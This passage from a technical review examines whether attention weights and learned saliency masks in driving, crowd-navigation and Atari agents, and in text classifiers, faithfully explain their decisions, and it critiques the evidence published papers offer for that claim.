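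With 120 runs per agent, this result is much less likely to be luck than most of the comparisons in earlier sections. But it doesn't show that attention caused the improvement. The ego-attention agent also shares its encoder between vehicles, which the fully connected agent doesn't, and receives exact positions, which the convolutional agent doesn't. An agent that averaged the encoded vehicles would have both advantages without attention weights, but the experiment didn't include one.

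### What the weights showed

One of the two heads attended to vehicles coming from the left, and the other to those in front and to the right. Both gave most weight to vehicles on course to collide with the ego-vehicle and little to those that were far away or posed no conflict. The weight on a vehicle tended to rise as it came closer.

In one scene, the agent has stopped at the intersection and attends to an approaching car whose destination isn't yet clear. When the car begins to turn right, out of the agent's way, the attention on it drops at once and the agent accelerates. Over a complete episode, the attention moves from each car to the next as they pass. When a head has no more cars to attend to, it puts its weight on the ego-vehicle. This gives the softmax a natural place, missing in Mott's agent, for weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

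These observations are plausible, but Leurent and Mercat made them by looking at pictures and did not remove any vehicle to check whether the action depended on it. In the scene with the turning car, for example, the change in the car's heading alters both its key, which sets the weight, and its value, which the decoder uses. The agent might have accelerated because of the new value even if the weight had stayed the same.

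The attention weights also can't show what the agent has learned about the rules of the road. When Leurent and Mercat trained a second agent on a road where it had priority, it drove more aggressively from the same starting position because it had learned that other cars would yield. None of the seven numbers encodes priority, so this knowledge is in the network's parameters, and no highlight over the vehicles can show it.

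The missing test would be simple. An experimenter could record a few thousand states, delete one vehicle at a time from the list, run the network again, and measure how the three action values change relative to each other. With at most 14 other vehicles, this takes at most 14 extra runs per state. If the highlight is faithful, deleting vehicles with large weights should usually cause large changes.

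Such a test should also compare the weights with distance alone. Weights tend to rise as vehicles approach, so they might predict the effect of a deletion only because close vehicles matter more. Setting a vehicle's weight to zero in both heads and rescaling the others would give the same result as deleting it, because the vehicle affects the action only through those heads.

### Robots in crowds

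Pedestrians pose a similar problem for a robot that has to reach a goal on the other side of a crowd. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used attention to combine any number of people into one vector. Their network first computes an embedding $e_i$ for each person from the robot's state $s$, the person's state $w_i$ and a local map $M_i$ of the people nearby. It then computes a score from this embedding and the average embedding $\bar e$ of everyone in the crowd:

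$$e_i=\phi(s,w_i,M_i),\qquad u_i=\psi(e_i,\bar e),\qquad c=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(u)_i\,h_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is a further transformation of $e_i$. The last part of the network estimates the value of the state from $s$ and $c$, so the robot's own state can again affect the estimate without passing through the attention.

In simulation, people walked across a circle with a radius of 4 metres and reacted to each other but not to the robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 500 test cases. An agent that read the people one after another with an LSTM succeeded in 95 percent of cases, and one that considered only one person at a time succeeded in 78 percent. The robot needed 10.46 seconds on average with the local maps and 10.55 seconds without them. *HiCrowd* (2026) still uses the version without maps, called SARL, as a baseline.

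The local maps improve the time slightly but make the weights harder to interpret. Each map covers a 4-by-4-metre square around a person and records the number and velocities of the neighbours in each cell, so a large weight on one person may be due to somebody walking next to them. In SARL, $h_i$ describes only the robot and person $i$, so each weight belongs to one person. But deleting someone with almost no weight still changes the average $\bar e$, which can alter everyone else's score, so the deletion formula for ego-attention doesn't apply.

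Chen and colleagues show the weights for one scene with five people. The person furthest away has the lowest weight, and a person walking away from the robot also has a low weight. The closest person has a high weight, but the highest belongs to a person who will probably come closest in the next few steps. This suggests that the network takes into account where people are heading as well as how near they are. However, Chen and colleagues interpreted this single scene by eye and did not remove any of the people to see what the robot would do.

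The picture also doesn't directly explain why the robot chose an action. The robot has 80 possible actions, combining 5 speeds with 16 directions. It estimates the value of the state that would follow each action, and each estimate has its own set of weights, so a single weight per person can't show why turning left was better than slowing down.

### A safety layer after the attention

*Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adopts ego-attention for an actor-critic agent that turns left, turns right or goes straight. Only the actor has attention, so the weights don't explain the critic's estimates. Before the attention assigns any weights, a hand-written rule limits the input to at most the five nearest vehicles within 75 metres and excludes any that are more than 5 metres behind the agent.

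After the actor chooses a target speed, a separate safety layer can correct it. This layer estimates how the speed will affect the time to a collision and makes the smallest change that keeps the estimate within a limit. In the version trained for a single route, its input is the state of the ego-vehicle and the nearest other vehicle. This input also bypasses attention, so the nearest vehicle can make the car brake even if its attention weight is close to zero.

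To find out what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues trained left-turning agents with and without attention and the safety layer, in two traffic simulators:

| Agent | SUMO, success | SUMO, time | CARLA, success | CARLA, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.4% | 12.37 s | 88.6% | 13.0 s |
| Attention | 94.5% | 13.08 s | 81.8% | 11.6 s |
| Safety layer | 93.9% | 14.56 s | 89.1% | 11.7 s |
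| Both | 98.3% | 10.35 s | 89.6% | 10.5 s |

Attention alone raised the success rate by 2.1 points in SUMO and lowered it by 6.8 points in CARLA. The combination did best in both. These figures measure how useful the whole attention module is, not whether its weights identify the right vehicles. As evidence about the weights, Liu and colleagues give two coloured pictures, which show the weight on the ego-vehicle when no other car is interacting with it and on the other car when the two meet.

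### Does attention follow danger?

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) measured attention over many scenes instead of inspecting a few. They studied three reinforcement learning agents that drive in scenes recorded from real traffic and have the same architecture but different rewards. Each agent receives 280 input vectors, or tokens. Of these, 40 describe the eight nearest road users at five time steps, 200 describe the road, and the rest cover the agent's own vehicle, traffic lights and the planned route.

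For the agent with the most complete reward, attention to other road users correlated moderately with collision risk within episodes. The mean rank correlation over 31 scenes with varying risk was 0.291, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Pooling all time steps gave only 0.088, because scenes differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. In the 16 scenes with the strongest correlation, the share of attention on other road users rose from 3.9 percent at low risk to 6.8 percent at high risk, but a rise is expected in scenes selected for a strong correlation.

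Attention also differed with the reward. In an agent that was only penalized for violations such as collisions, tokens for the planned route received 7.1 percent of the attention. In a second agent, which was also rewarded for following the route, they received 33.5 percent. They received 16.4 percent in a third agent, which had the same route reward plus a reward for comfort and penalties for speeding and getting too close to others. In some scenes, attention to other road users rose with danger in the third agent and fell in the second, with correlations of 0.61 and −0.39 in one scene.

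Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute these reversals to the reward alone. This is too strong, because agents trained with different rewards drive differently and soon face different situations in the same scene. They also compare only one trained network for each reward, and another training run might distribute its attention differently. They leave open whether the attention weights reflect what the agent bases its decisions on, and they don't test this by removing anything from the scenes. An agent could attend more to other cars when it is in danger and still base its braking on something else.

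### Deleting every object in 80,000 scenes

A removal test exists for a driving network that learned by imitation. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, PlanT, to copy a rule-based expert from a list of vehicles and route segments. They claimed that its attention weights identify the most relevant objects more reliably than methods based on convolutional networks do. They tested this indirectly, by giving a rule-based driver only the object with the most attention and measuring how well that driver avoided collisions. This can show that the object was important for safe driving, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on it.

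Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested the plan directly, using the successor PlanT 2.0. They generated more than 80,000 scenes in CARLA, deleted each object in turn and ran the planner again. For object $o$, they recorded the change in planned speed $\Delta v_o$ and the average displacement of the planned path $\mathrm{ADE}_o$, and combined them into

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \mathrm{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \mathrm{m}}\right).$$

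An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is above 1. The two limits come from a flaw in the planner, whose output depends on the order of the objects in the list. In 99 percent of cases, reordering alone changes the speed by at most 2.0 metres per second and the path by at most 1.5 metres.

The planner has eight layers with eight heads each, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez needed a rule for combining 64 sets of weights. They tried the average over the last layer's heads, the sum over all heads and layers, and rollout, which multiplies the layers' weights together and accounts for residual connections. They then ranked the objects by score, found the first drop of more than a factor $\beta$ between consecutive scores, and counted every object above that drop as highlighted.

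The last layer alone did worst at every threshold. The sum highlighted more of the relevant objects than rollout did, but also more irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for the sum, which Renz and colleagues also used. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention highlighted, and precision is the share of highlighted objects that were relevant.

| Measure | Straight, one lane | Straight, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
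|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one highlighted object | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two highlighted objects | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The table reports recall at $\beta=1.1$ and precision at $\beta=2.0$, the best threshold for each, so its results are more favourable than any single threshold would give. Even so, when the attention highlighted one object on a straight road, deleting that object left the plan more or less unchanged in about three out of four cases. When two objects were relevant, the attention highlighted about one of them on average. In one example at an intersection, it highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving but not another that was crossing the ego-vehicle's path.

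Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that the attention tends to focus on the object directly ahead. They suspect that the planner learned this from the expert, which sets its speed based on the car in front. They explain the low precision by noting that the relative speed of that car also matters. This explanation fits poorly with their description of the input, which lists each object's position, heading and class but not its speed. A simpler contributing factor may be that attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so one object can stand out even when no object affects the plan.

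Some of the apparent errors may come from the test itself. An object counts as irrelevant even if removing it changes the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second, which a passenger would notice. The attention score sums the weights from 20 outputs that determine the path and only two that determine the speed, so it could hide an object that matters only for braking. The test also lacks a comparison with a simple rule such as "highlight the car ahead", which would show whether the weights add any information. But these objections don't explain why attention missed half of the relevant objects in scenes with two relevant objects, since removing any of them changed the plan by more than the limits.

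The result also can't be transferred directly to ego-attention. After the first of PlanT 2.0's eight layers, the vector for one car may already contain information about others, so a car can influence the plan through its neighbours' vectors. Ego-attention has only one layer, so a car can't influence the action this way. The deletion formula implies that ego-attention should rarely give a very small weight to a vehicle whose removal changes the action, but it could produce just as many false alarms.

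An experimenter can leave a vehicle in the scene and change only the attention it receives, instead of deleting it. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) does this in a model that plans a trajectory from images and language. It adds a positive number to the attention scores of the image tokens that show one vehicle, then measures how far the trajectory moves. The opposite intervention, attention knockout, adds a large negative number to the scores of selected attention connections to test whether the model needs them.

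In the earlier example, adding 1 to B's score would raise its weight from 0.24 to 0.47 and the output from 3.97 to 4.28, with all three vehicles still present. If such a change alters the planned trajectory, attention to that vehicle can affect the driving. But this doesn't establish how much the vehicle's original, smaller weight contributed to the original plan.

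## Learned masks that mark the pixels an agent needs

An agent that receives only an image has no list of vehicles or other objects to weight, so several designs compute a mask, a grid with one number for each position in the image, and multiply the pixels or features at each position by that number. A position with a value near zero then contributes little to the action. Mott's agent produces four attention maps and adds up the weighted features across positions. The designs below keep the weighted values in their original positions, so later layers can still distinguish left from right, and they produce a single mask for each output they explain.

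### Masks between the layers

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, placed a mask in the standard network of the Deep Q-Network, between the convolutional layers and the fully connected ones. A small convolutional module computes a number $x_i$ for each cell of the feature grid, turns it into a mask value $m_i$, and multiplies the cell's feature vector $f_i$ by it:

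$$m_i=\ln(1+e^{x_i}),\qquad f'_i=m_i f_i.$$

This function, SoftPlus, is always positive and has no upper limit. Its values don't have to sum to one, so the mask can be dim everywhere when nothing on the screen matters, which isn't possible with a softmax.

Nikulin and colleagues used PPO to train five agents for each version on each game, and tested each agent in 8,192 episodes. Their Sparse version keeps the standard layers and gives a coarse picture. The Dense version gives a sharper picture because each cell in its layers covers only a small window. To fit into memory, however, it has to add up all the cells after the mask.

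| Game | No mask | Sparse | Sparse, mask normalized | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 ± 2,569 | 6,634 ± 2,361 | 6,584 ± 2,159 | 866 ± 415 |
| Breakout | 618 ± 209 | 624 ± 211 | 598 ± 200 | 532 ± 173 |
| Enduro | 3,808 ± 1,670 | 5,094 ± 1,876 | 4,524 ± 1,807 | 2,114 ± 2,164 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 ± 1,701 | 5,421 ± 1,517 | 3,409 ± 1,275 | 4,977 ± 1,253 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 ± 37 | 2,440 ± 382 | 1,161 ± 348 | 1,368 ± 517 |
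| Space Invaders | 3,867 ± 3,627 | 9,359 ± 13,230 | 11,206 ± 10,441 | 1,549 ± 831 |

The Sparse version scored about as well as the network without a mask, or better, with 8.9 percent more parameters. The Dense version scored much lower in most games. Summing the cells probably causes part of this loss, because it also lowered the Sparse version's score from 6,634 to 3,356 in BeamRider and from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro. A plain sum loses the cells' positions, which is why Mott's agent needs its position code. Nikulin and colleagues also conclude that normalizing the mask makes the agent worse. The table supports this for Ms Pacman and Seaquest but not for Space Invaders.

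A mask value in this design doesn't measure a cell's share of influence, because the fully connected layer has separate weights for every cell and can undo the mask's effect. A cell with a mask value of 0.1 and a weight of 20 contributes twice as much as an equally active cell with a mask value of 1 and a weight of 1, although it looks ten times darker. Nikulin and colleagues examined the maps by eye and compared them with human gaze, but they didn't alter a trained agent's mask to see whether its actions changed.

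Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has one mask for the policy and another for the value estimate. Three convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM process the frame, and the network then splits into two branches. In each branch, one convolution produces features $F$, and another, followed by a sigmoid, produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The product $F\cdot M$ goes to the output layer.

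The agent's memory comes before the masks, so everything it remembers must also pass through them. In Mott's agent, by contrast, the second LSTM bypasses the attention map. In both agents, the convolutional LSTM can still move information between cells.

Itaya and colleagues trained each version five times and report the best run. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes. For the inverted version, they replaced the trained agent's policy mask $M$ with $1-M$, which makes bright cells dark and dark cells bright.

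| Game | No mask | Both masks | Policy mask inverted | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662.0 | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,573.3 | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 18,531.8 | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 28,341.1 | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,728.2 | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

The only large gain is in Seaquest, where only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen. This may be luck, since Itaya and colleagues report only the best of five runs. One variant of Nikulin's Dense agent averaged 10,052 in the same game with a standard deviation of 11,853, which suggests that it learned to refill its oxygen in some runs but not in others.

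Inverting the mask brought the agent close to random play in every game. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the mask marks areas that are useful for getting a high score. The test shows that the policy depends on the mask, but it changes the bright and dark areas together, so it can't show that only the bright ones matter. Suppose the ball's cell has a mask value of 0.9 and 99 background cells have 0.1 each. Inversion makes the ball nine times weaker and the background nine times stronger, a combination the output layer has never received. The agent might fail because of the amplified background even if the ball hardly mattered. Setting only the bright cells to zero, and in a separate run only the dark ones, would distinguish these explanations.

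Itaya and colleagues also edited frames of Seaquest. When they pasted in a fish, both masks marked it and the submarine attacked it. When they pasted in a full oxygen gauge while the submarine was rising to refill, the policy mask immediately stopped marking the gauge. The submarine rose for two more frames and then dived, so the full gauge had evidently changed the agent's behaviour even though the policy mask did not mark it.

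### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

The cells in Nikulin's and Itaya's masks cover overlapping windows, so the masks don't show exactly which pixels a bright cell refers to. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) say errors arise because an object in the overlap of several windows can light up several cells, and because enlarging the mask to the size of the screen shifts it. They tried to solve these problems with the Interpretable Feature Extractor, which the project page *Pay attention to windows* promotes.

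The size of the shift follows from the layer's dimensions. With filters $L$ pixels wide that move in steps of $S$, a frame of width $W$ produces $(W-L)/S+1$ cells. Stretching these cells over the whole frame draws the left edge of cell $m$ away from the place where its window begins, by a distance of

$$D=mS\left(1-\frac{1}{1+(S-L)/W}\right).$$

For example, a frame 84 pixels wide with $L=8$ and $S=4$ gives 20 cells, each drawn 4.2 pixels wide. The window of the last cell ($m=19$) begins at pixel 76, but the cell drawn on the map begins at 79.8, so $D=-3.8$. If $L=S$, the windows don't overlap and $D$ is zero.

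The displacement comes from how the mask is drawn, although Pham and Cangelosi call it unavoidable with ordinary convolutional networks. Nikulin and colleagues avoid it by drawing each cell's full window, but this makes their pictures blurrier, and an object can still light up several cells. Non-overlapping windows solve both problems, because each cell then corresponds to its own square of pixels.

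The extractor has two parts. The first, called Human-Understandable Encoding, receives the last four frames in grey and applies only non-overlapping convolutions, which produce a feature vector $z_i$ for each square. Two fully connected layers $f_{att}$ turn each vector into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into a mask:

$$e_i=f_{att}(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k)},\qquad z_i^{masked}=\alpha_i z_i.$$

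The second part, Agent-Friendly Encoding, processes the masked vectors with ordinary overlapping convolutions and passes the result to the layers that choose the action. Its residual connections start after the mask, so they don't bypass it. In the main experiments the agent has no recurrent memory, so all the information it gets about the last four frames has passed through the mask.

A single mask shows both the "what" and the "where" of Pham and Cangelosi's title, since a bright square has a position and an object under it. The two words don't correspond to the two parts described above. In Mott's agent, the same words refer to the content and position parts of a query. The mask shows "where" more precisely than "what". A bright square over the ball in Pong doesn't show whether the agent used the ball's shape or its movement across the four frames, and because the frames are stacked, the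 mask often shows a trail instead of a single object.

Pham and Cangelosi also argue that several attention heads give inconsistent pictures. In the published maps of Mott's agent, the player's figure appears in head 3 in Space Invaders but in head 1 in Riverraid. In Space Invaders, the attention on the enemies is shifted to the upper left in head 2 and to the lower left in head 4. A person therefore has to work out what each head does in every game.

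This is inconvenient, but the change from head 3 to head 1 isn't evidence of a contradiction, because Mott's team trained a separate agent for each game and the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their connections would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Separate heads can also carry information that a single mask loses, such as which regions matter for the policy and which for the value estimate.

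Pham and Cangelosi built the extractor into a version of Rainbow, a value-based method that combines several improvements to the Deep Q-Network, and trained it for 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. The scores are percentages of the human level.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 922.43 | 139.75 |
| Attention after overlapping convolutions | 955.48 | 145.99 |
| First part only | 896.16 | 133.52 |
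| Complete extractor | 944.36 | 157.21 |

The mean and median column headings are swapped in the published table, which must be a mistake. If the median were 922 percent, at least 29 games would have scored at least that much, and the other 28 would need to average about −670 percent to bring the mean down to 140 percent.

The complete extractor did about as well as the versions without a sharp mask. The table doesn't show how much scores varied across training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Pham and Cangelosi say the first part scored lower on its own because it lacks parameter sharing, but a convolution uses the same filter at every position whether or not its windows overlap. The score is more likely lower because an object's features change abruptly when it crosses the border between two squares.

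They also report that the extractor beat Mott's agent on six games, with a mean of 1,970 percent against 1,797 and a median of 1,550 percent against 1,513. They compared only six games because Mott's code wasn't available and training the agent took a lot of computation. This result doesn't show that the extractor plays better in general, because the mean and median that Mott and colleagues published for all 57 games are both far above the extractor's, although Mott's agent also trained for much longer.

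The evidence for interpretability is weaker still. Pham and Cangelosi point out that no standard benchmark exists and "intuitively claim" that their masks are clear and accurate in every game. They judged this by looking at the masks, and didn't remove bright squares or ask other people to use the pictures. Such gaps are common. Of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counts only 55 that compare their explanations with those of other methods, and the same number that include a user study.

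Pham and Cangelosi report clear masks regardless of how well the agent scores. They consider this a strength of the design, but it also suggests that clarity depends little on whether the agent has learned what matters. They also ran an agent trained on the game Krull in the game Hero, and vice versa, and the masks still marked objects. They conclude that the mask stays reliable on unfamiliar input. Another possible explanation is that the mask marks anything that stands out from the background, whether or not the task depends on it. In games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, however, some agents learned to do nothing, which left the screen static and blurred the masks, so Pham and Cangelosi ran these games several times.

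### A mask fitted to a finished agent

The designs described so far require training a new agent. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) start with an already trained agent. They record 50,000 states with the agent's actions, freeze its parameters, and train a second network to cover as much of the image as possible without changing what the agent does.

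The mask network reuses the agent's own convolutional layers and adds a decoder, which enlarges their output to a mask $m(s)$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Training changes only the decoder. The masked image $m(s)\odot s$ goes into the frozen agent $\pi$, and the loss for a batch of $N$ states is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi(m(s_i)\odot s_i)-\pi(s_i)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert m(s_i)\rVert_1\right].$$

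The squared difference is a behaviour-preserving term, which is zero if the agent gives the same output for the masked image as for the full one. The $L_1$ norm is a sparsity term, which penalizes each pixel in proportion to its mask value. The constant $\alpha$, normally 0.04, sets the trade-off between preserving the agent's behaviour and darkening the mask.

In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the agent outputs a speed and a steering angle, each between −1 and 1, so the behaviour-preserving term can't exceed $\tfrac12(2^2+2^2)=4$. If the norm were a plain sum over the image's 19,200 pixels, 100 fully lit pixels would add a penalty of 4, and an entirely black mask would do at least as well as any mask with more than 100 fully lit pixels. The published masks show long stretches of the lane markings, so the program presumably averages over the pixels. Lighting 5 percent of the image then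 adds a penalty of 0.002, as much as a steering error of about 0.06 would add.

Multiplying the input by a mask turns hidden pixels black, so the mask cannot show or hide an important object that is already black. Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel in Tennis for this reason.

The mask is a post-hoc highlight, because the original agent chose its actions from the complete image and would behave the same without the mask. It resembles built-in attention in that it multiplies the input and the agent acts on the result, but this happens only while the mask network is being trained or tested. If someone deployed the masked version, the mask would be an intrinsic part of that new system, which may behave differently from the original.

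Shi and colleagues trained the driving agent and the mask on one Duckietown map and tested them on ten. The masked agent earned a higher return than the original on nine of them. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask keeps the relevant information and filters out the rest. But if removing the background improves the driving, the background must have affected the original agent's actions. The mask hides that influence, so it gives a misleading account of why the original agent drove worse.

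To assess the masks, Shi and colleagues marked the centre line and the right edge line by hand as the "true" features of the road. They then measured the feature overlapping rate (FOR), which is the share of these features that the mask shows, and the background elimination rate (BER), which is the share of everything else that it hides. A mask that shows the whole image has a FOR of 1 and a BER of 0. They trained masks with different values of $\alpha$ for the same agent and compared both rates with the masked agent's return on four maps:

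| Squared correlation with return | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOR | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.271 |
| BER | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| FOR × BER | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

The masked agent drove best when the mask showed the lines and hid most of the background. This is reasonable evidence that the frozen agent can drive by the lines, but not that the original agent ignored everything else, because the "true" features are those a person would expect it to use.

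Shi and colleagues also use the masks to explain failures. In two of the maps, the car reaches a left turn between grass and a lake, a scene absent from training. The mask gradually shifts from the white edge line to the lake and the grass, and the car gets stuck. The researchers call this attention shift and suggest that the agent can no longer identify which features matter.

However, the scene was also unfamiliar to the mask network, which may have failed to mark the line even though the agent could still have used it. In the masked system, such an error would also contribute to the failure, because the agent can't follow a line that the mask has hidden. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the original agent the complete frames, repainting the lake, and checking whether the steering changes.

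### Many masks can preserve the same behaviour

Suppose a frozen driving agent brakes if it sees at least one of two red lamps. A mask that shows only one lamp, left or right, preserves this behaviour as well as a mask that shows both, and it shows half the area. The sparsity term therefore favours showing one lamp, and the random starting values of the mask network may determine which. A person looking at the mask would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the hidden lamp.

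The loss favors the smallest sufficient mask, which rules out needlessly large masks but doesn't determine which of two equally small ones the network learns. It is also why the mask hides the second lamp in the example. Training several mask networks from different starting values would help more. A feature that all the masks show is probably hard to replace, while one that only some of them show may be one of several alternatives. Shi and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

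Shi and colleagues show that the mask for a given agent changes with $\alpha$. As the penalty rises, the bright areas shrink to the inner sides of the lane markings and the stretches close to the car. They interpret the order in which features disappear as a ranking of importance. But the penalty applies to each pixel, so the order also depends on their size. If a large and a small object affect the action equally, showing the large one adds more to the penalty, so it will tend to disappear first.

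The objection is weaker for masks that are part of the agent. A different training run may produce a different mask, but it also produces a different agent, and each mask shows the values by which its own agent multiplies its features. These values are still partly arbitrary, because a network could halve them and double the features without changing its actions. The softmax in the Interpretable Feature Extractor rules out this particular change by making the mask values sum to one.

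### When the shape of the mask carries the answer

A mask can also preserve the behaviour while showing nothing the decision was based on. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* using L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to reveal, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels. When they let the selector reveal only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the predictor still named the right digit in 96.0 percent of cases. The value of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's location.

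The same could happen in a game with two actions. Suppose an agent must move left when the ball is in the left half of the screen and right when it is in the right half. A mask network sees the full frame, and the policy sees only the masked one. Both train together, with a penalty for every lit pixel. They could settle on this arrangement:

| Position of the ball | What the mask shows | What the policy receives | Action |
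|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | One grey wall pixel in the corner | One grey pixel on black | Left |
| Right half | Nothing | A black frame | Right |

The agent plays perfectly, although the mask never shows the ball. If the ball covers four pixels, the penalty for showing it is four times the penalty for showing the corner, so training favours the code. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the right answer and there are at least as many pixels as possible answers, the optimal mask shows at most one pixel.

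This highlight would even pass the remove-and-keep tests on the masked frame. Keeping only the lit pixel leaves the action at "left", and removing it changes the action to "right". Moving the ball in the game itself would reveal the code, because the action would change even though the mask had never marked the ball.

A milder form of the problem affects features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features and prove that masks trained in this way tend to omit them. For example, a mask network could show the car ahead when a traffic light is green and the pedestrians when it is red. The policy can then infer the light's colour from which of these is shown, so the mask never has to show the light. In their tests on artificial data, L2X marked the control flow feature in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, though it mattered in all of them.

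The oxygen gauge in Itaya's Seaquest experiment may be a case of this kind. The policy mask marked the gauge while oxygen was low and left it dark once the gauge was full. A dark gauge could itself signal to the output layer that the submarine can dive. The agent's memory is another possible explanation, and the published frames aren't enough to determine which is right.

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, called REAL-X, is to keep the predictor from learning the code. The predictor $q$ trains on images in which a random mask $r$ hides each pixel with a probability of one half, while the selector learns to choose a mask $s$ for it:

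$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(y\mid x, r)],\qquad \max_s\ \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(y\mid x, s)-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer for image $x$, and $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of pixels shown. The shape of a random mask carries no information about the image, so the predictor has to learn from the visible pixels. A predictor trained this way can also evaluate other methods' masks. It identified only 11.4 percent of the digits from the single pixels L2X chose, which is little better than guessing among ten, but 86.7 percent from the pixels REAL-X chose.

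Shi's method has some protection against codes because the agent is frozen, so it can't learn that a lit corner means "left". But the agent learned to act on complete images, not mostly black ones, so its response to a masked image may be arbitrary. Gradient descent could therefore find a mask that triggers the right action without showing what the agent normally uses. Training the agent on randomly masked images from the start would reduce this risk, as Tang and Ha did in Pong, where they removed random patches to improve robustness.

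One of Shi and colleagues' comparisons lacks this protection. They trained new agents that saw only the pixels inside a mask. In Enduro, these agents scored 2,755 with Shi's masks, 1,741 with masks from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 820 with masks from gradients. Jethani and colleagues warn against this kind of test because a newly trained network can learn to use information encoded in the masks themselves. The higher scores show that Shi's masks are useful to a new agent, but not that the original agent used the same pixels.

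The three built-in designs train the mask and the policy together, which allows codes to develop. They don't penalize lit pixels, so training doesn't reward short codes, though it doesn't prevent codes either. The codes a mask can form depend on how much of the screen can influence each mask value. In the Interpretable Feature Extractor, each score $e_i$ depends only on the pixels of its own square, and the rest of the screen can affect that square's brightness only through the softmax total. The ball can dim a corner square by taking a larger share of the weight, but it can't make the corner light up while its own square stays dark.

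## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a decision

An element that is almost dark on the map can dominate the weighted sum, as in the earlier example of the score display. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on values of 0.1 and 5, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.5. If both values were 2, the output would be 2 for any weights that sum to 1, so the map could change completely without affecting the action.

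Whether the second element also "matters more" depends on how an experimenter measures it:

| Measure | Weight 0.9, value 0.1 | Weight 0.1, value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the sum per unit change in the value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the sum | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Change in the sum after deleting the element | 4.41 | 0.49 |

Deleting the first element has the larger effect because the softmax then gives all the weight to the second. So anyone who claims that attention weights match or don't match "importance" has to say how they measure importance. Researchers began arguing over such claims in 2019, in work on programs that classify text.

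### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks trained on ten datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and questions about news articles. Most of their results concern a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention step adds up these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

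They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out, the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For contrast, they tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Where the table has two figures, each is for one class.

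| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may add noise to these figures. But the same noise would affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally more than 0.2 higher.

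The last column is the most useful for people who design agents, because it shows that agreement was much better when each vector contained information about only one word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM reduces agreement because it mixes information between words before the attention step, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

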